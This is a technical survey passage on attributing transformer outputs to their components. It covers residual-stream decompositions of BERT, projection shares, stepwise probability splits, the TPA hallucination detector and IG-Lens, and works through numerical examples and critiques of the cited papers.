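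The plain sum of component outputs no longer gives the vector that a sublayer reads. If the vector before the unembedding is also a weighted average, we must multiply each component's output by its weight before taking the dot product with $w$. Suppose the three vectors in the small example have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The final vector is $(1.2, 1.4)$, its root mean square is 1.304, and the component terms are +0.307 for the embedding, +1.150 for attention and −0.690 for feed-forward. These add up to the correct logit difference, 0.767. Without the weights, the terms would add up to 1.534, and attention and feed-forward would appear to cancel. The weight is part of the component's term, not a separate term, as with a router's weight on an expert. In the block version, all components in a block share that block's weight.

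Descriptions of the method also conflict on what the weights apply to. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, write that the standard method averages cumulative states, and propose averaging the change made by each sublayer instead. *Depth Memory*, *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) all describe the standard method as averaging separate outputs. If the weights apply to cumulative states, a component's total weight is the sum of the weights on every state that contains it. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the three states in the small example, the embedding would have a total weight of 1.0, attention 0.8 and feed-forward 0.3. It is safer to check such a model's code before decomposing it.

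In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether the weights, which are easy to record, measure importance. The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and eight blocks. Each of 200 prompts listed two to four names with a word or number assigned to each, and the model had to choose the one assigned to a particular name from four possible answers. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time by setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. The rescaling should have little effect of its own, because each sublayer normalises its input.

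The groups are the embedding, the current unfinished block, the most recently finished block and all older finished blocks. Because they are based on depth rather than type, and a block's sum contains both attention and feed-forward outputs, the results can't provide totals for those two families. The table shows how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell when a source was removed from the input to all sublayers, to attention only, and to feed-forward only. The last two columns give the average weight on each source.

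| Source removed | All | Attention only | Feed-forward only | Weight in attention | Weight in feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 7.25 | 0.13 | 6.38 | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Current block | 4.18 | 2.44 | 1.25 | 0.338 | 0.603 |
| Older finished blocks | 1.80 | 1.89 | −0.19 | 0.368 | 0.083 |
| Latest finished block | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

Without the embedding, accuracy fell from 54% to 23.5%, about what guessing would give. Nearly all the drop came from feed-forward blocks in the first third of the model. Older blocks mattered mainly to attention in the last third.

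For comparison, Javadov ran the same test on an ordinary model of the same size, loaded into the Attention Residuals code with source weights set by a formula. The current source had an average weight of 0.84. Removing it lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other source lowered it by at most 0.02. The weights only reproduce the formula, although they look like measurements of information flow.

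Even in the model that learned them, the weights were a poor guide to the effects of removing a source. Feed-forward blocks gave the current block more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage. One possible reason is that a weight doesn't account for the length or direction of the vector it multiplies, the same problem that makes attention weights misleading in BERT. Javadov also averaged the weights only at the final token of correctly answered prompts, but measured the damage over all 200 prompts, with the sources apparently removed at every position. The embedding may therefore have mattered most at earlier tokens, which the reported weights don't cover.

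## A four-family split of BERT

In a post-norm model, each normalisation rescales everything written before it, so the plain sum of component outputs doesn't give the final vector. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, worked out the correct sum for BERT. They split the final vector at each position, rather than a logit, into four families: input, attention, feed-forward and bias. (Their input term is the embedding.)

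### How far each vector shrinks

BERT-base has 12 layers, so it has 24 sublayers, each followed by a LayerNorm. One more LayerNorm acts on the embedding before the first sublayer. Call that norm number 0 and number the others from 1 to $K$. If $x_{k-1}$ is the vector that reaches sublayer $k$ at some position and $F_k$ is the sublayer's output there, the next vector is

$$x_k = \gamma_k \odot \frac{x_{k-1} + F_k - \mu_k \mathbf{1}}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k,$$

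where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the other symbols are the gain, mean, scale and bias of LayerNorm, as before. The norm multiplies everything in $x_{k-1}$ and $F_k$ by $\gamma_k/\sigma_k$. The next norm multiplies the result by $\gamma_{k+1}/\sigma_{k+1}$, and so on up to the last one. A vector $v$ that enters just before norm $k$ therefore ends up in the final vector as $r_k \odot v$, with

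$$r_k = \frac{\gamma_k \odot \gamma_{k+1} \odot \cdots \odot \gamma_K}{\sigma_k\, \sigma_{k+1} \cdots \sigma_K}.$$

Now separate each sublayer's output into a constant $b_k$ and the rest, $\tilde F_k$. Attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even ones, so the final vector is

$$x_K = r_0 \odot e + \sum_{k\ \text{odd}} r_k \odot \tilde F_k + \sum_{k\ \text{even}} r_k \odot \tilde F_k + c.$$

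These are the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms, in that order. The sum is exact as long as every $\sigma_k$ is the value from the actual run. Mickus and colleagues checked that it matched BERT's own vectors to within 0.0000001 per entry.

The number of remaining norms can make a large difference. For example, a two-layer model without the extra norm at the start might have gains all equal to 1 and scales of 2, 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

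| Component | Norms still to come | Total divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 | 9 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If all five components wrote the same vector, the feed-forward total would be twice the attention total, only because each feed-forward block comes after the attention block in its layer. In a pre-norm model, the order would make no difference because all the terms share one final divisor.

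### What the bias family collects

The bias term $c$ contains five kinds of vector:

- the output bias of each attention block
- the value biases of its heads, multiplied by the output matrix
- the output bias of each feed-forward block
- the bias $\beta_k$ of each norm
- the mean shift $-\mu_k\mathbf{1}$ of each norm

The first three make up $b_k$. In full,

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \odot b_k + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( r_{k+1} \odot \beta_k - \mu_k\, r_k \right),$$

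where $r_{K+1}$ is a vector of ones, because nothing rescales the last norm's bias.

The mean shifts are an odd fit for this family because $\mu_k$ depends on the text, so they are not learned constants. Mickus and colleagues could also have divided them among the other terms by subtracting each vector's own mean from it, as Kobayashi and colleagues did when they measured context mixing. Both methods give the same final vector but different family totals. The difference may be small. If all gains were equal and the norms had no biases, the final vector would have a mean of zero, and the mean shifts would contribute nothing along its direction. Mickus and colleagues don't report the mean shifts separately, so we can't tell how much of BERT's bias term comes from them.

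The learned biases contribute different amounts on different inputs because the scales in $r_k$ vary, but their directions are fixed. All the constants that enter just before the same norm share every later factor, so together they contribute one direction. Each mean shift also has a fixed direction. BERT-base has 25 directions of each kind, so the bias term lies in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, while the full vector has 768.

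### The projection share

To compare the families, Mickus and colleagues use the dot product of each term with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length. For a term $t$ and final vector $x$, this *projection share* is

$$s(t) = \frac{t \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The shares always sum to one because the terms add up to $x$, so their dot products with $x$ add up to $x \cdot x$, the squared length in the denominator. This is the same calculation as for a logit difference, except that it uses the final vector's direction instead of a direction between two tokens. The two directions can give very different results, as the earlier example shows. The components there add up to $(3, 4)$, with a squared length of 25.

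| Component | Vector | Projection share | Term for "France" minus "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.12 | +0.566 |
| Attention | (2, 1) | 0.40 | +0.849 |
| Feed-forward | (0, 3) | 0.48 | −0.849 |

The feed-forward block has the largest share of the vector, but it pushes the answer away from "France".

A share can also be negative or greater than one. If the attention term were $(6, 2)$ and the feed-forward term $(-4, 2)$, the final vector would be the same, but attention's share would be 1.04 and the feed-forward share −0.16. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, note that the share equals the cosine between the term and the whole vector, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. It is therefore negative whenever the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Because shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, "30% of the vector" is a convenient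 but loose description of a share of 0.3.

### Shares across BERT's layers

Mickus and colleagues computed the shares on 10,000 English sentences (almost 900,000 word pieces) from European Parliament proceedings. The derivation also works at earlier layers, so they could track the shares through the model.

The input has the largest share at first, but falls to 0.045 by the last layer. Attention's average share never exceeds 0.3 and is only slightly larger than that of the bias term. The feed-forward share is about 0.4 or more in most layers. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and still makes up as much as 23% of the final vector. It shifts the vectors towards one region of the space, which may help explain why BERT's vectors for unrelated words tend to point in similar directions.

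Mickus and colleagues add that feed-forward terms pass through fewer norms than attention terms, which probably affects their size. The gap between the two families correctly describes the final vector, since the norms have shrunk the attention terms more, but it doesn't measure how much each family contributes to the model's computation.

They also ask whether it makes sense to explain transformers through attention alone if attention accounts for only 30% of the vector. The question is fair, but a low share doesn't make attention unimportant, because the share, like direct logit attribution, credits each piece of content only to the last block that wrote it. Similarly, an input share of 0.045 doesn't mean that the final vector has lost track of the original word, because later sublayers can write that information again.

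The feed-forward term is also the hardest to analyse further. With the attention weights held fixed, an attention block is a linear function of its inputs, but a feed-forward block is not. The best linear map that Mickus and colleagues fitted from each block's input to its output left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

Two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one trained to recognise names and the other to answer questions about a passage, had much lower input and bias shares than the original. The name model differed from the original mostly from layer 8 upwards, while the question-answering model's attention share had already changed at layer 1.

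### Reading words from the family sums

Mickus and colleagues then tested what information each family sum contains. They chose 15% of the word pieces in their sample and followed BERT's training procedure, which hides 80% of the chosen pieces, replaces 10% with random ones and leaves 10% unchanged. They tried to recover the original word piece from one family's sum or from several added together, using either BERT's own output matrix or a newly trained linear classifier. The classifier scores below are averages over five runs.

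| Family | Alone, BERT's matrix | The other three, BERT's matrix | Alone, learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.08% | 57.17% | 15.06% |
| Attention | 39.64% | 49.41% | 49.28% |
| Feed-forward | 1.36% | 35.23% | 53.77% |
| Bias | 4.44% | 32.45% | 9.72% |
| All four together | 57.33% | n/a | 55.69% |

The feed-forward sum alone scores 1.36% with BERT's matrix, which is worse than guessing "the" every time (6%). With a learned classifier, it scores 53.77%, the highest of the four. The sum therefore contains the information, but BERT's matrix can't decode it without the bias term. Adding that term raises the score with BERT's matrix to 48.78%. It makes almost no difference with the learned classifier, probably because that classifier can learn its own offset.

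BERT's matrix was trained on the full vector, so its results for one family alone are hard to interpret. Attention scores 39.64% alone, 22.20% with the feed-forward sum added, and 57.17% with the bias term added as well. A low score for a single family may only mean that the vector lacks other terms that were present when the matrix was trained.

The input's score of 15% with a learned classifier doesn't show that the embedding contains anything about hidden words. One in ten of the chosen pieces was never changed, and copying those while guessing "the" for the rest would score about 15.4%.

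Attention did better on word-sense disambiguation (deciding, for example, whether "bank" refers to money or a river) and on recognising names in WNUT 2016, a standard dataset. For word senses, Mickus and colleagues compared each vector with its five nearest neighbours among uses of the same word, and also trained a small classifier. For names, they used BERT either as released or already fine-tuned on a different name dataset, and reported F1, which combines precision and recall.

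| Family | Senses, neighbours | Senses, classifier | Names, original BERT | Names, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 54.4% | 58.1% | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Attention | 64.1% | 66.7% | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Feed-forward | 62.5% | 64.6% | 30.8 | 38.7 |
| Bias | 55.4% | 57.3% | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| All four together | 63.9% | 66.0% | 32.3 | 38.5 |

Choosing each word's most common sense scores 57%, so the input and bias terms contain almost nothing useful for this task. Attention scores higher than feed-forward, and leaving feed-forward out of the full sum raises the classifier's score slightly, from 66.0% to 66.7%. Mickus and colleagues' description of attention as "crucial" for word senses seems too strong, because the feed-forward sum scores only two points lower and its classifier makes many of the same predictions. On names, the scores vary so much between training runs that the lead after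 fine-tuning could be noise.

### Share, readable content and use

A large share means a family makes up much of the final vector, and readable content means a classifier can extract some information from the family's sum. Neither shows that the model uses the family. Showing that requires changing something and observing the effect.

The masked-word results come close to testing how much BERT uses each family. Leaving one family out of the final vector and then applying BERT's own matrix shows how much the last step depends on that family, with everything before it unchanged. Accuracy falls by 24.9 points without the bias term, 22.1 without feed-forward, 7.9 without attention and 0.2 without the input. The bias term matters most by this measure, although its share is at most 23% and it contains almost no readable information about the hidden word. The test covers only the last step, so attention's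 7.9 points don't include its indirect effect through the feed-forward blocks.

Whether an answer can be read from the residual stream also depends on the method used. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks on six language models, or 72 combinations. The logit lens read the correct answer in 61 of them. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, added one more, and a small neural network added another five. All three methods failed in the last five. Adding a vector that represents the task to the stream still made the model give the right answer in those cases, with scores between 0.46 and 0.90, so a model may be able to produce an answer that a classifier can't find.

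A classifier can also succeed by memorising words instead of finding general information. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, checked for this by training the same classifiers on random labels, one for each word form. Their classifiers identified a word's base form well in early layers, but scored almost as well on the random labels. The same control would be useful for the family sums.

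### Variation between training runs

The shares above come from one trained copy of BERT-base and two models fine-tuned from it. To test how far such results generalise, Mickus and Vázquez studied the decoders of six translation models, which also use the post-norm layout. Three translated Russian into English and differed only in the random seed. The others translated from Slavic, Indo-European or an even wider range of languages. A translation decoder has separate attention blocks for the source sentence and for the translation so far, so the split has five families.

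Mickus and Vázquez compared each family sum with the full vector by cosine and relative length, and tracked both measures during training. Changes in them generally correlated with changes in translation quality over the whole test set, but the strength of the correlation depended on the seed. For the bias term's cosine, it was 0.10 with one seed and 0.41 with another. For individual sentences, the correlations were often much lower.

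The measures' averages over the test set were also almost the same whether the model read a reference translation or searched for its own, with rank correlations above 0.98 across training. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because both averages follow the same course of training, and an average can hide differences between sentences.

Only half of the statistical tests confirmed the expected result that models differing only in their seed resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on other languages. None of the confirming tests was for a second method, which divides the vector by where its content came from (source sentence, translation so far or biases) instead of by component type. Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry is often specific to one model. BERT's shares are therefore best treated as describing only the copy of BERT that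 was measured, at least until someone repeats the measurement on copies trained from other seeds.

In the follow-up, the sums matched the actual vectors closely enough only in 64-bit arithmetic, even though the models had been trained with 16-bit numbers.

### Later tests on decoder-only models

Later studies of decoder-only models measure related quantities instead of repeating the four-family split. Most of these models are pre-norm, so feed-forward terms no longer have the advantage of passing through fewer norms. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. In most layers, attention makes up 40% to 60% of what the sublayers add at text tokens. The balance is more even than in BERT, but the study compares vector lengths layer by layer, so its percentages aren't projection shares.

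Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length and direction of sublayer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Around the middle of the model, the outputs became much shorter relative to the residual stream, especially those of attention. In much of the first half, they pointed partly against the stream, so any that were short enough would have negative shares of the updated stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as erasing earlier content, but caution that a sublayer may also write something new without affecting the cosine between its output and the stream. When they skipped whole layers, late ones mattered as much to the model's predictions as early ones, despite adding much less to the stream.

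Attention and feed-forward can also have opposite effects on the stream, which their shares wouldn't show. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, which reflects how many directions the vectors spread over, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the layer where their representations are most compressed. Attention increased effective rank by about 5%, and feed-forward reduced it by about 7%.

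Summing can also lose readable information. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained classifiers to recognise how two entities in a sentence are related, such as parent and child, from the internal vectors of three Llama models and one Qwen model. Using only what attention brought from the first entity, the classifiers scored about 65% with each head kept separate and about 60% with the heads added together. An attention total for the whole model adds up far more than this, so a low score for a family sum doesn't show that the separate components lack the information. Popovič and Färber also stress that their attributions explain the classifier's decision, not the language model's computation.

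The most direct test of removing a family total uses a model designed for it. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built a small decoder that keeps two running sums, one for the embedding and attention outputs and one for feed-forward outputs. Setting the first sum to zero raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89 (36%), while setting the second to zero raised it to 3.12 (9.5%). This doesn't show that attention matters more than feed-forward, because the first sum also contains the embedding. Attention also takes the content it moves between positions only from the first sum, so zeroing that sum in every layer would leave attention with almost nothing to move. In another version, Kerce and Fox kept only the embedding in the first sum and put all other outputs in the second, and the loss was practically the same (2.66 compared with 2.67).

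## Splitting a probability instead of a logit

Logit terms can't be converted into shares of a probability, because the softmax that produces the probability isn't linear. So a list of logit terms can't be restated as "attention supplied 40 points of a 70% probability", even though that would be easier to understand.

### Why logit terms don't convert

If "France" and "Italy" are the only possible tokens and $d$ is their logit difference, the probability of "France" is

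$$p = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

This curve is steep around $d = 0$ and almost flat at both ends, so the effect of adding a fixed amount to $d$ depends on the starting point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This lowers the name's probability by 0.231 if it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.017 if it starts at 0.99. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes another 9.22 logits, although the increase is less than one percentage point.

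Converting each term to a probability separately doesn't work. Two terms of 2 would each become $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and their sum would be 1.76, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability.

The choice of unit also affects intervention results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, and the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

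### Credit from before-and-after differences

The *stepwise split* credits each component with the change in a readout from just before it to just after it. Let $x_0$ be the embedding, $x_k$ the residual stream after sublayer $k$, and $R$ a readout, meaning any function that turns a vector into a number. The credits are

$$s_0 = R(x_0), \qquad s_k = R(x_k) - R(x_{k-1}).$$

Adding them up gives

$$R(x_0) + \big(R(x_1) - R(x_0)\big) + \cdots + \big(R(x_K) - R(x_{K-1})\big) = R(x_K).$$

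Every value except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to $R(x_K)$. If the model's output $P$ differs from $R(x_K)$, adding the term $P - R(x_K)$ makes the total equal $P$.

The proof holds for any function $R$. With the closing term included, the credits would add up to the correct probability even if $R$ returned the average of the vector's entries. A correct total therefore shows only that the subtraction is right in a stepwise split, whereas in direct logit attribution it shows that the list of components and the divisor are right.

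If the readout $R$ is linear, the two methods agree. With a frozen divisor and $R(x) = w \cdot x/\rho$, a sublayer that writes $F_k$ gets credit $w \cdot F_k/\rho$, which is its usual component term. When $R$ is nonlinear, the methods can differ, and the order of the components matters.

### The order determines the credit

Suppose the logit difference starts at 0 and components A and B each add 2. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881 and then to 0.982.

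| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.381 | 0.101 | 0.482 |
| B, then A | 0.101 | 0.381 | 0.482 |

The two components have the same effect on the logit difference, but whichever comes first gets almost four times the credit. A model's layers run in a fixed order, so the split is at least well defined. Averaging over all possible orders would give A and B equal credit, but this has a drawback that a later section discusses.

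Order can also distort family totals, because attention comes before feed-forward in every standard layer. In a two-layer model where each of the four sublayers adds 1 to the logit difference, both families have a logit total of 2. If the difference starts at 0, attention's probability total is 0.303 and feed-forward's is 0.179. If it starts at −4, the two probability totals swap, because the later steps then fall on the steeper part of the curve. In a model with dozens of layers, each step is smaller and the order within a layer matters less, but the depth at which a family makes most of its contribution still matters a great deal.

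With a realistic vocabulary, the probability usually starts near zero, which favours late components. Suppose 100,000 tokens begin with equal logits, and two components each raise the logit of "France" by 5.76 without changing the others. The first raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.003 and the second raises it from 0.003 to 0.5, so the second gets more than 99% of the credit.

Log-probabilities reduce this problem. In the same example, the two components raise the log-probability by 5.75 and 5.07. But a third component that adds another 5.76 to the logit would raise the log-probability by only 0.69, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern in Llama-7B, where scores based on probability favoured neurons in the deepest layers and scores based on log-probability favoured somewhat earlier ones.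 The paper uses log-probability because it identified important neurons in both groups of layers.

*Back Attention* (2025) uses the same log-probability score for individual neurons. It adds one neuron's output to the layer's input and measures the increase in log-probability. Because it measures every neuron in a layer from the same input, the scores don't telescope and needn't add up to the layer's total.

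### TPA's seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) uses a stepwise split to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds documents relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. A hallucination here is a response with content inconsistent with those documents.

Their readout multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and applies a softmax, without the final normalisation:

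$$\Phi(x) = \big[\text{softmax}(x W_U)\big]_y.$$

For each token $y$ in the response, they divide its probability among seven sources.

| Source | Credit |
|---|---|
| Initial embedding | The readout of the embedding |
| Feed-forward | The change across each feed-forward block, added over layers |
| Query | A share of the change across each attention block |
| Retrieved documents | A share of the same change |
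| Earlier response tokens | A share of the same change |
| Current token | A share of the same change |
| Final norm | The model's actual probability minus $\Phi$ of the finished stream |

The attention total is the sum of the four attention sources. Any bias is counted with the sublayer that adds it, so there is no separate bias family. The final norm has its own term, unlike in direct logit attribution with a shared divisor.

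### What the norm's term measures

The usual logit lens applies the final norm to every state it reads, as in the formula in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025). Lu and colleagues apply the norm only once, at the end, so their earlier readouts come from an unnormalised stream. The model never unembeds such a stream, so it doesn't use those probabilities. The norm's term is the difference between the model's output and the output of a hypothetical model with the same stream but no final norm.

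The small example shows how much this choice matters. The embedding is $(1, 0)$, attention writes $(2, 1)$, feed-forward writes $(0, 3)$ and $w = (2, -1)$. The model gives "France" a probability of 0.638, which the table splits using three readouts.

| Readout | Embedding | Attention | Feed-forward | Final norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm until the last step | 0.881 | +0.113 | −0.113 | −0.243 |
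| Each state divided by its own root mean square | 0.944 | −0.041 | −0.266 | n/a |
| Each state divided by the final divisor, 3.536 | 0.638 | +0.167 | −0.167 | n/a |

Every row adds up to 0.638, apart from rounding, but the sign of attention's credit differs between rows. Attention raises the dot product with $w$ from 2 to 5, which favours "France". It also more than triples the stream's root mean square, so the logit difference falls from 2.83 to 2.24 when the readout normalises each state. With only two tokens, a component's credit in the last row always has the same sign as its logit term, because the divisor never changes.

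TPA's terms also depend on the length of the stream vector, as logit terms do when they aren't divided by the shared divisor. If every component in the example wrote a vector twice as long, the probability would still be 0.638, but the norm's term would change from −0.243 to −0.344, and attention's from +0.113 to +0.018.

In a large model, the scale of the residual stream could dominate the result. If the stream's entries are small, the unnormalised logits are all close to zero, the readout stays close to uniform at every depth, and nearly all of a confident prediction is attributed to the norm. If the entries are large, the readout can reach almost 1 too early, and the norm's term is then negative. A large norm term may therefore reflect the stream's scale more than anything the norm did for that token.

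### Dividing attention's share

Lu and colleagues divide the change across an attention block in two stages. First, they compute what each head adds to the logit of $y$ without normalisation, $\Delta z_h$, and give the head a share of the block's change $\Delta P_{\text{att}}$ using a softmax:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{att}} \cdot \frac{\exp(\Delta z_h)}{\sum_j \exp(\Delta z_j)}.$$

Every weight is positive, so every head's share has the same sign as the block's total. Suppose one head raises the token's logit by 1, another lowers it by 3, and the probability falls. The weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the method attributes 98% of the fall to the head that raised the logit.

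A head that writes nothing also gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If one head in a 32-head layer adds 2 to the logit and the other 31 add nothing, the active head gets 19% of the credit and the others split the remaining 81%.

Lu and colleagues justify the rule with a first-order approximation,

$$\Delta P_{\text{att}} \approx p(1-p)\sum_h \Delta z_h + \mathcal{E},$$

where $p$ is the readout before the block and $\mathcal{E}$ covers the heads' effects on other tokens. This supports shares proportional to $\Delta z_h$, with their signs, rather than to $\exp(\Delta z_h)$. They chose the softmax because proportional shares become unstable when the heads' logits add up to nearly zero. That is a real difficulty, but it would be safer to report the signed first-order terms and leave the rest as a remainder.

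The second stage divides each head's credit among the query, the documents, the earlier response and the current token in proportion to attention weights, ignoring what the head copies from each position. In the earlier example, a head put a weight of 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.1 on "is", but only the value vector from "Paris" affected the logit difference. Splitting by attention weight would still give "is" 10% of the credit. The query comes first in TPA's prompts, so a head that attends mostly to the first token adds to the query's score even if it copies almost nothing from there.

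Neither rule affects the attention total, because the shares always add up to the block's change. The total depends only on the readout and the order. The separate scores for the query and the documents are much less reliable.

### A hallucination detector

Lu and colleagues use the scores as inputs to a classifier, where they can be useful even if they are a poor explanation. *ReDeEP* (2024) had linked hallucinations to attention heads that fail to carry over the retrieved text and to late feed-forward blocks that add too much of the model's stored knowledge. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the other sources matter too.

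They label each word in a response with its part of speech, then average each source's credit over the nouns, the verbs and so on. Seven sources and 18 parts of speech give 126 features. An ensemble of five XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees, uses these features to predict whether the response contains a hallucination.

The main dataset is RAGTruth, which has human labels. For Qwen3-8B, Lu and colleagues generated new responses to RAGTruth's prompts and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. Claude's accuracy was 82% on 450 responses with human labels. The table compares TPA with the best score from any earlier method Lu and colleagues tested. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random faithful one.

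| Model | F1, TPA | F1, best other | AUC, TPA | AUC, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.798 | 0.773 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.870 | 0.800 | 0.910 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.549 | 0.824 | 0.792 |

The largest F1 gains are on Mistral and Qwen, but those comparisons included only two other methods. The small F1 lead on Llama3-8B isn't statistically significant. Lu and colleagues also tuned the classifier's settings for that model on the available data before running cross-validation, so the test examples may have influenced the settings.

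The AUC comparison on the second dataset, Dolly (AC), contains an error. The column gives 0.514, 0.584 and 0.365 for *ReDeEP* on the three Llama models, but these nearly match the correlation coefficients in *ReDeEP*'s own results. *ReDeEP* reports AUCs of 0.795, 0.842 and 0.735, compared with 0.713, 0.816 and 0.761 for TPA, so it does better on two of the three models. The F1 scores don't have this problem, and on F1 TPA beats *ReDeEP* on every model except Llama2-7B. The dataset has only 100 examples, so all of these differences are weak evidence.

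On RAGTruth, averaging each source over all the words in a response, instead of separately for each part of speech, lowered F1 by 1.8 to 4.6 points across the Llama and Mistral models.

Removing the norm source lowered F1 by 5.83 points on Llama3-8B, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that earlier work overlooked an important source. A simpler possible explanation is that removing it also removes the model's confidence. The other six sources come entirely from unnormalised readouts and attention weights, so the model's actual probability for a token enters the features only through the norm's term. Lu and colleagues note that low probability is a strong sign of hallucination and that their scores capture it. A detector that used only the final probability, averaged by part of speech, would help separate the two explanations, but their ablations don't include one.

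The norm's scores on numerals are also hard to interpret. A high norm share on numerals pushes the classifier towards "hallucination" in Llama2-7B and away from it in Llama2-13B. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the norm differently to regulate their output. But two models can't establish a trend with size, and their residual streams may simply have different scales. The seven sources also add up to the token's probability, so the features overlap, and the direction in which the classifier uses one can depend on the others. Still, the reversal shows that a rule such as "distrust numbers with a high norm share" wouldn't transfer from one model to another.

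### IG-Lens keeps the norm inside the readout

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks between which layers a model produces the probability of its answer. The readout includes the final norm at every depth:

$$f(x) = \big[\text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(x)\, W_U)\big]_y.$$

This removes the need for a separate norm term, since $f$ of the final residual stream is the model's actual output. The intermediate readouts are still hypothetical, because the model unembeds only the last state, but their scale no longer depends on the length of the residual vector.

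The name refers to integrated gradients, a method that moves from a baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up the gradient along the way. Nguyen applies it to the path from one chosen layer's state to the next, $x_{j-1}$ to $x_j$:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x_{j-1} + a(x_j - x_{j-1})\big) \cdot (x_j - x_{j-1})\, da = f(x_j) - f(x_{j-1}).$$

The integral equals the difference between the readouts at its two ends. Nguyen's default procedure adds up the changes in $f$ over small steps instead of using gradients, which gives the same difference whether there are 4 steps or 64. Subtracting successive logit-lens probabilities would therefore give the same scores without the intermediate steps.

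TPA gave an exact additive split of a probability across layers about six months before Nguyen's result, although with a different readout. Nguyen describes his result as the first such split to his knowledge. IG-Lens scores whole layers, so it doesn't give separate totals for attention and feed-forward. Reading the residual stream between the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer would give those totals, but they would depend on order in the same way.

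In an example with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the question is "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and the answer is "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The table shows three of the answer's tokens. The model splits "Hanoi" into two tokens, "H" and "anoi". The last column shows the remainder of each token's total.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
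| "capital" | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| "is" | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| "anoi" | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |

Layer 12 is the first layer in the table, so its score of 0.959 covers everything between the baseline (an average of the hidden vectors over the sequence) and that layer. The score therefore doesn't show that layer 12 itself produced "capital". Nguyen notes that the scores depend on which layers a researcher selects. The negative score at layer 14 is more informative because it shows that the token became less readable there before recovering.

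The sum is exact, but the readout skips every later attention and feed-forward block, so a layer gets no credit for information that those blocks use. A layer's total effect would include that influence, but total effects overlap and generally don't add up to the probability. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and chooses the exact sum. However, he recommends component decompositions such as direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total causal effect. This recommendation is wrong, because direct logit attribution also leaves out everything that passes through later components, and measuring a total effect requires an intervention.

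Nguyen verified that the scores add up to within rounding error, which follows from the telescoping. Nguyen also proposes a test of whether the scores identify important layers, but reports no results from it. The test defines a token's onset as the earliest layer by which the readout has made a set fraction of its total change and stays at or above that fraction afterwards. Removing the onset layer should then lower the token's probability more than removing a layer with little credit. Even a good readout might fail this test, because removing a layer also changes what all the later layers do.

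### The same subtraction applied to effective rank

The stepwise split works for quantities other than predictions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* applies before-and-after differences to the effective rank of a prompt's token vectors, which the study defines as

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' variation that lies along direction $i$. If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If almost all of it lies along one direction, the effective rank is close to 1.

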